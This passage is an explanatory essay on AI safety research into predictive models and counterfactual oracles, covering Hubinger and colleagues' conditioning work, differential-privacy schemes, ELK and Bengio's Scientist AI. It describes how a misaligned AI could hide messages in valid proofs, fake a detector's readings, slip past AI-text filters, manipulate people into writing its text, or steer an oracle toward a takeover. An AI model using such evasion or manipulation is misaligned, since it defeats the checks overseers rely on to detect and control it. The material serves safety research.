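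Kelly and colleagues show that models with recent cutoffs can be much stronger than the historical ones. Their largest model scored 72% on HellaSwag, close to the 76% scored by Google's Gemma-3-4B, which is similar in size and has no date limit. They conclude that a date limit reduces performance very little, but their model averaged 58% over seven tests while Gemma averaged 69%, and on easy science questions the gap was 27 percentage points. These scores are for the 2024 model, whose training text includes two years in which AI writing was spreading. Kelly and colleagues train on text in date order, so their 2021 model was trained on less text.

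Developers could build larger date-limited models. Kelly and colleagues used at most 1 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in their web collection, which covers 2013 to 2025. For talkie, Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But the supply of old text can grow only as people digitize more of it, while developers without a date limit can keep adding new data.

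### Asking for less

Users can also accept that some requests are unsafe and stop making them, which Hubinger and colleagues call asking for less. A request should stay within both what the model can do and what some group of people could plausibly have produced. Exceeding either limit makes it more likely that the predicted author is an AI.

The human limit depends on how carefully the user chooses the condition. With a careless prompt, requests might become unsafe as soon as they exceed what an average person would write. Conditions that describe expert teams, more time or slower AI development could raise the limit toward the best work any conceivable group of people could do. Such a group might include thousands of specialists working for decades, so its best work would be well beyond any one person's ability. The user could read the predicted results much sooner than the group could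 produce them.

Conditioning can't safely produce work beyond the reach of any human society, however capable the model becomes. Hubinger and colleagues therefore don't expect it to work for AI systems of unlimited ability. They hope that work between the average and the best human level would be enough to reduce the danger from AI, for instance by helping people find a method that works for stronger systems.

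In practice the limit is lower than the best human work, because a result that people could produce may still be very unlikely. With a baseline of 0.001, for example, it is far too risky to request a brilliant proof that people would find in only one world in 10,000.

By 2026, the strongest AI systems could do some work in mathematics and programming better than nearly all specialists. In those fields, a developer who keeps its systems within the human limit gives up abilities that competitors can use. Systems can improve more before reaching the limit in longer research projects, where people still choose the questions and judge the results.

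Excellent work has also become weaker evidence of a human author, as happened earlier with chess. Suppose AI systems write 24% of pages, and proofs of a certain quality appear on 1 in 100 AI-written pages but only 1 in 1,000 human-written ones. A page with such a proof then has a 76% chance of being written by AI. Most of these AI authors may be harmless, but the user can no longer assume that the model will predict a human author just because a human could have produced the result.

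The limit applies to abilities that users draw out by conditioning a predictor. Developers of the strongest current systems also reward them for completing tasks. This training can produce abilities beyond the human level, regardless of who would have written the answer. To the extent that these systems still work as predictors, the same danger remains. If they have instead become agents with aims of their own, keeping requests modest does not make them safe.

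Talkie and TypewriterLM, the models with the least exposure to AI writing, can't yet do research at the level of an ordinary specialist. Their own ability therefore limits what users can request well before the human limit does.

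## Limiting what reaches the reader

Users who can't find a world safe enough to predict may still be able to limit what reaches them from a dangerous one. They can read fewer answers, accept only answers that leave little room for a message, keep AI writing out of the training text, or ask how likely a claim is to be true instead of asking for a document.

### Short answers that still steer a decision

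A choice from a list of k options carries log₂ k bits of information, so a low-bandwidth oracle with eight permitted answers passes on 3 bits, while a page of text can hold thousands. No AI could fit its own design into 3 bits, and if all eight answers are acceptable to the users, the most harm an AI can do is get them to pick the worst of the eight.

However, users may misjudge what they could live with. In cousin_it's example, one of the options would stop a misaligned AI that is about to appear. Suppose users will score the chosen project from 0 to 1 after a year. Project A would score 0.6 and would stop the AI. Project B would score 0.3, but leaves a 50% chance that the AI takes over and enters a perfect score. The expected score for B is

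0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65

The oracle therefore recommends B. The users see only one letter, so they have nothing to examine for signs of manipulation. A system that only predicts scores would also rank B higher, because B's expected score really is higher.

For this to work, the AI needs some reason to enter a high score after the oracle has already made its recommendation. Users could avoid the problem by scoring the project before any new AI could interfere, but then they couldn't ask about long-term results.

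### Proofs that a machine can check

Users could also accept only proofs that a computer can check, regardless of who wrote them. They choose a theorem, ask for a proof in a formal language and run a checking program. If the program works correctly and accepts the proof, the theorem is true even if a misaligned AI wrote the proof.

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. People don't know how to formally verify most of what they would want from a powerful AI, and the checker is likely to have weaknesses, especially if anyone looks at the output. For the rest of their analysis, they mostly assume that reading a model's prediction of what a malign superintelligence would say is always fatal.

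A valid proof can still carry a hidden message. If its author can choose between two equally good ways of writing each of 1,000 steps, those choices can encode 1,000 bits. Software could delete the proof and report only whether the checker accepted it, which leaves one bit, but then mathematicians would learn nothing from the argument. Similarly, a proof that a program sorts a list correctly doesn't show that the program never sends the list to someone else, unless the users asked for proof of that too.

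### An alarm in the predicted world

A commenter on Armstrong's analysis of bucket chains suggested that an oracle could return an error whenever its predicted world contains a misaligned AI. The commenter imagined a computer that can simulate the rest of the universe exactly, assuming that its own output is a string of zeros. People in the real world build a detector for misaligned AI, so the simulation contains a copy of the detector. If that copy goes off, the computer returns an error.

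A program could also search the simulation directly. If users are sure that only molecular nanotechnology could defeat their defenses, the program can look for it and return an error if it appears. The program would also return an error if people invented the technology themselves.

The commenter's other version looks for any process that is trying to influence the oracle's output. Ordinary users do this too. In the predicted world, they might run a medical trial and type the results into an unconnected keyboard just so the oracle's readers can learn them. The commenter suggested exempting anything that runs on neurons, and hoping that no AI could make a copy of itself out of neurons. Even then, the detector would catch only deliberate transmission. It would miss an AI that wrote propaganda for the people around it, even though the oracle might repeat that propaganda.

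No real predictor has an exact description of the world to search. A language model has only what its camera recorded, and an AI could fake a detector's readings like any other observation. Suppose 10% of predicted worlds contain a misaligned AI, and the detector returns an error for 90% of those worlds and, by mistake, for 5% of the others. An answer that arrives without an error still has about a 1.2% chance of coming from a world with a misaligned AI. The AI systems that escape detection are also likely to be the most capable ones, and users select for them if they keep changing the question until the error disappears.

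The error can be useful as a warning. A forecast that an AI system will ruin the world is easier to trust than a forecast of a good outcome, because an AI whose goal is to be built would not benefit from faking its own failure, though it could benefit from faking a rival's.

### Learning from messages without reading them

In Armstrong's contest, the commenter Gurkenglas proposed a way to use predicted messages without reading any of them. If erasure occurs, people write a message to their past selves, and the oracle estimates the probability of every message they might write. The oracle assigns some probability to messages from a misaligned AI. Gurkenglas thought reading one message drawn from this distribution would be about as dangerous as living through the predicted period.

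Software would instead draw 100 messages and answer a question about all of them together. Suppose a misaligned AI wrote 10 of the messages to work together, and nobody can tell which ones. Gurkenglas wanted to limit their effect with differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics from private data, such as medical records, without exposing any one person. It adds enough randomness that changing one record barely affects the chance of any published answer. In this case, each message would be a record.

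1. The user chooses a question for which changing one message can move the exact answer by at most one step. An example is how many of the messages sound panicked to a simple text program.
2. The software works out the exact answer, called the default, but does not show it to anyone.
3. It gives each possible output a weight of 0.99^d, where d is the number of steps between that output and the default.
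4. It divides each weight by the total of all the weights to get a probability, then draws one output at random and shows it to the user.

Changing 10 messages moves the default by at most 10 steps, so d changes by at most 10 for any output. Each weight can therefore grow by a factor of at most 0.99^(−10), or about 1.11. The total can shrink by at most the same factor. The probability of any output can therefore rise by a factor of at most

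0.99^(−10) × 0.99^(−10) = 0.99^(−20) ≈ 1.22

If an output would have had a 1% chance with harmless messages in place of the AI's, the AI can raise that chance to at most 1.22%. This limit holds however intelligent the AI is, provided it wrote at most 10 of the messages. Gurkenglas counted each doubling of a probability as one bit of influence, so 10 messages give the AI about 0.29 bits.

The randomness limits the human authors in the same way. Changing all 100 messages can multiply an output's probability by at most 0.99^(−200), or about 7.5. The user can therefore learn at most 2.9 bits from all 100 messages, slightly less than the 3 bits in a choice among eight options. In the panic example, the software would report a number above 50 about 62% of the time if every message sounded panicked, and about 37% of the time if none did.

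Wei Dai objected that this would make many of the most desirable uses of a counterfactual oracle impossible, including all of his own contest entries, which asked for long texts such as journal articles. He added that counting panicked messages didn't seem very useful. Gurkenglas agreed that the method would completely scramble the messages for anyone trying to read them. If a million other texts could replace each message, 100 million lists would differ from the real list by one message, each with a weight of 0.99. The user would see the real list less than once in 100 million draws.

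Less randomness makes the answers more useful but gives the AI more influence. With 0.9 instead of 0.99, the count would be within 13 of the true number about three times in four, but the AI's 10 messages could raise an output's probability by a factor of up to 8.2. Drawing more messages doesn't remove this trade-off if the AI still writes a tenth of them. With 10,000 messages, it would write 1,000, and the limit on that factor would be more than 500 million even with 0.99.

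Gurkenglas suggested that the method might work better for questions where a slightly wrong answer does little harm. For example, users could ask for share prices and look for a trading strategy that would make money even if some of the forecasts were fake. A median gives some of this protection without added randomness. If 90 of 100 price forecasts are honest and the AI sets the other 10 arbitrarily high, the median moves up by only about five places among the honest forecasts. A set of 100 research papers has no comparable middle value. Gurkenglas also pointed out that traders would compete to take more risk, since whoever assumed the lowest chance of misaligned AI would win the market.

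### Keeping AI writing out of the camera

Developers could instead remove AI-written text from the training data and keep recent work by people. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model trained this way would learn that the text it sees is never written by AI, even though that text often discusses AI. It might then predict a human author for even the most brilliant document. Unlike a model trained only on older text, it could also learn from the latest research.

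Any AI text that gets past the filter contradicts this rule. Suppose 24% of the collected pages contain AI text. If a filter removed 99% of those pages and mistakenly removed 1% of the others, about one in 315 of the remaining pages would contain AI text. The model might then learn that AI text is rare rather than absent. Traits can also pass between models through text in which no reader would notice them.

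Making AI text rare would still help. In an earlier example, the model gave a hidden AI a baseline probability of 0.001, and the user asked for something people would produce in 1 world out of 1,000. This made a human and an AI author about equally likely. If the filter keeps only 1 in 100 AI texts but nearly all human ones, and the model accounts for this, the chance that the author is an AI falls from about 50% to about 1%.

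That calculation assumes that the hidden AI's text is as easy to catch as a chatbot's. A capable AI could write text that the filter classifies as human-written. The model might also learn a narrower rule than the developers intended, for example that its camera never shows text this particular filter would catch. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody understands how models generalize such details of their training data.

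They think another objection may be fatal. A misaligned superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wants, and the filter would keep that text because humans wrote it. If the AI could do this half the time, the chance that it was behind the text would be about 34% instead of 1%. A milder form of the problem already occurs when researchers take an idea from a chatbot and explain it in their own words.

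### Asking the model what it has inferred

A predictive model that accurately predicts a hidden AI's text must contain some information about who wrote it. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model uses but does not report. If users could reliably extract this information, they could discard any answer that had more than a 1% chance of being written by an AI. They could also condition the model on there being no misaligned AI, instead of on observations that an AI might have faked.

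In 2021, Christiano and co-authors described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which remains unsolved. Developers can train a model to answer questions about the world only with examples whose answers people can check. On these examples, a model that reports what it has inferred gives the same answers as one that predicts what a careful person would say, so developers cannot tell from this training which kind they have. The answers differ when something has fooled the person. In the vault example, if a thief has taken the diamond but the camera still shows it in place, the first model would answer that the diamond is gone and the second that it is safe. Hubinger and colleagues designed their conditioning strategies for developers who have not solved this problem.

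*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain its data instead of imitating the people who wrote it. One part would generate theories about the world, and the other would use them to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty. The paper suggests using the system to help scientists, to check the actions of other AI systems for danger and to help research how to build more intelligent AI safely.

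The project gained a more detailed design in 2026. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains, without technical detail, the aim of limiting a system's goals and means of acting, but not its intelligence. The safety case by Bengio and colleagues later that year builds on the idea of recording most text as claims that people made. When someone claims x, the system must consider "x is true" as one possible explanation of why they said it. A component called the Explainer suggests explanations, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

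Bengio and colleagues expect such explanations to do well because a single fact can account for what many people say, in different languages and on different occasions. They treat this as an assumption that developers should test.

This design would help with faked research. In the earlier example of an alignment solution with endorsements, 87% of the time a language model would show the user a fake made by an AI. A Scientist AI that had reached the same estimates could instead report a 9% chance that the solution works, which would warn the user without showing them the document.

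The user needs to have a proposed solution before asking whether it works. The Explainer can suggest ideas, and the code around the Predictor can also ask an untrusted AI agent for them. If people read those suggestions, they could again be reading a manipulative AI's text. For this reason, the design includes a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to compare the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it gives none. The system withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds is above a set limit. For example, if releasing the answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by

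ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.70

With a limit of 0.5, the user would get no prediction. If the Predictor infers that a misaligned AI probably wrote a text, it should also predict that releasing the text is dangerous. An ordinary language model could make the same inference and still output the text.

The design also partly addresses the problem of self-fulfilling answers. If several answers would each come true once people read them, the code around the Predictor chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. The founder who asked about her startup could then find out why the system announced 0.9 instead of 0.1.

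### Whether Scientist AI answers the concern

The main mathematical result in the 2026 safety case concerns a different danger, which is that training might produce a Predictor that is itself misaligned. Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training could multiply this share. They then show that

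chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

For example, if R were one in a billion and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. They have not measured either number in a real system.

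Other AI systems can influence even a Predictor that has no goals and makes the best possible use of its data. The safety case assumes that such an ideal Predictor behind the guardrail would be safe. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data would contain enough information to recognize the relevant dangers. They also require that nobody has selected the data to steer what happens after the system's release. They think such selection would be hard and very unlikely to happen by accident, but a misaligned AI that writes or selects web pages might do it on purpose.

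The paper leaves the safety of several interacting Predictors to future work, so its result does not cover oracles that predict one another. The guarantee also excludes malicious prompts and agents built on top of the Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because a model might contain information it cannot put into words. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system may omit information but won't lie. Users could still be in danger if it failed to mention a hidden AI.

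The design would also require developers to train the Predictor from scratch rather than start from an existing language model. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, reports that some critics doubt the approach would be that sound in practice or arrive soon enough to matter. For now, developers using Scientist AI could ask a better question about a suspicious text, but they would have no guarantee that another AI hasn't influenced the answer.

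### How the risk adds up over many answers

Even a safer kind of answer becomes dangerous if users read enough of them. If each of n answers independently has a probability p of containing a misaligned AI's text, the chance of encountering such text at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in 100 is 63%. If the answers are fully correlated, so that either all or none of them are dangerous, the chance stays at 1%. The expected number of dangerous answers is one in both cases, but full correlation is much safer if a single dangerous answer is enough to cause a disaster.

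The truth may lie between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model assigns a fairly high probability to misaligned AI. If it does, each answer independently has a 10% chance of containing text written by a misaligned AI. Otherwise, no answer does. The average risk per answer is still 1%, but the chance of at least one dangerous answer among 100 is about 10%.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that users who split a problem among parallel runs give those runs similar conditions, so that their risks are more closely correlated. But if the model itself assigns a 1% chance to the author being an AI and samples each answer separately, similar conditions won't make the samples agree on whether the author is an AI.

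Hubinger and colleagues also consider running the same question several times and taking a majority vote. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and the misaligned AI always gives the wrong one. With three independent runs and a 1% risk in each, the chance that the majority is wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Across 100 questions, the chance of at least one wrong majority is about 3%, compared with 63% for single runs. Software has to count the votes without anyone reading the separate answers. The method also assumes that generating the AI's text is safe if nobody reads it, but Hubinger and colleagues warn that the predicted AI might try to hack the computers running the model. Voting doesn't help if the runs are fully correlated, because they would all be wrong together.

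With long texts, voting can increase the risk. People rarely write the same page twice, but a misaligned AI could always choose the same wording. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of producing the AI's page and otherwise produces a different human page every time. Out of 11 runs, the AI's page would appear at least twice, and so win the vote, about 30% of the time, compared with 10% for a single run. Software could compare what the pages mean instead of their exact wording, but it would then have to interpret text written to mislead.

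### Careful users among careless ones

These precautions protect others only if everyone with a powerful predictor uses them. A reader who acts on a misaligned AI's text might build the AI, which would then threaten people who never saw the text. If a careful team reads 100 answers, each with an independent 0.01% chance of containing such text, the team's total risk of encountering it is about 1%. But if 1,000 other people each read 10 answers with a 0.1% chance per answer, at least one of them will almost certainly encounter it.

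Careless use is likely because training a powerful model is expensive, while trying a new prompt costs almost nothing. A competitor might copy a careful team's model but ignore its rules about what to ask. Even a member of the careful team might ask about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or check what a share will cost when they retire. Both questions are about a time decades ahead, when misaligned AI could be common.

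A company that runs the model on its own computers can block some dangerous prompts, limit the length of answers and count how many it gives out. These controls no longer work if someone steals the model. The controls also make the model less useful, so users who want long answers or forecasts of the distant future have a reason to go to a less careful provider.

Other people's use can also make the next question more dangerous for a user who has followed every precaution. If people take unusual actions because of predictions, and news of those actions enters the model's data, the model may assign a higher probability to a hidden AI manipulating events. Suppose this raises the baseline probability from 0.1% to 0.2%. A user who accepts a 1% risk could previously ask for a result with about a 10% chance of happening without a hidden AI, but would now need one with about a 20% chance.
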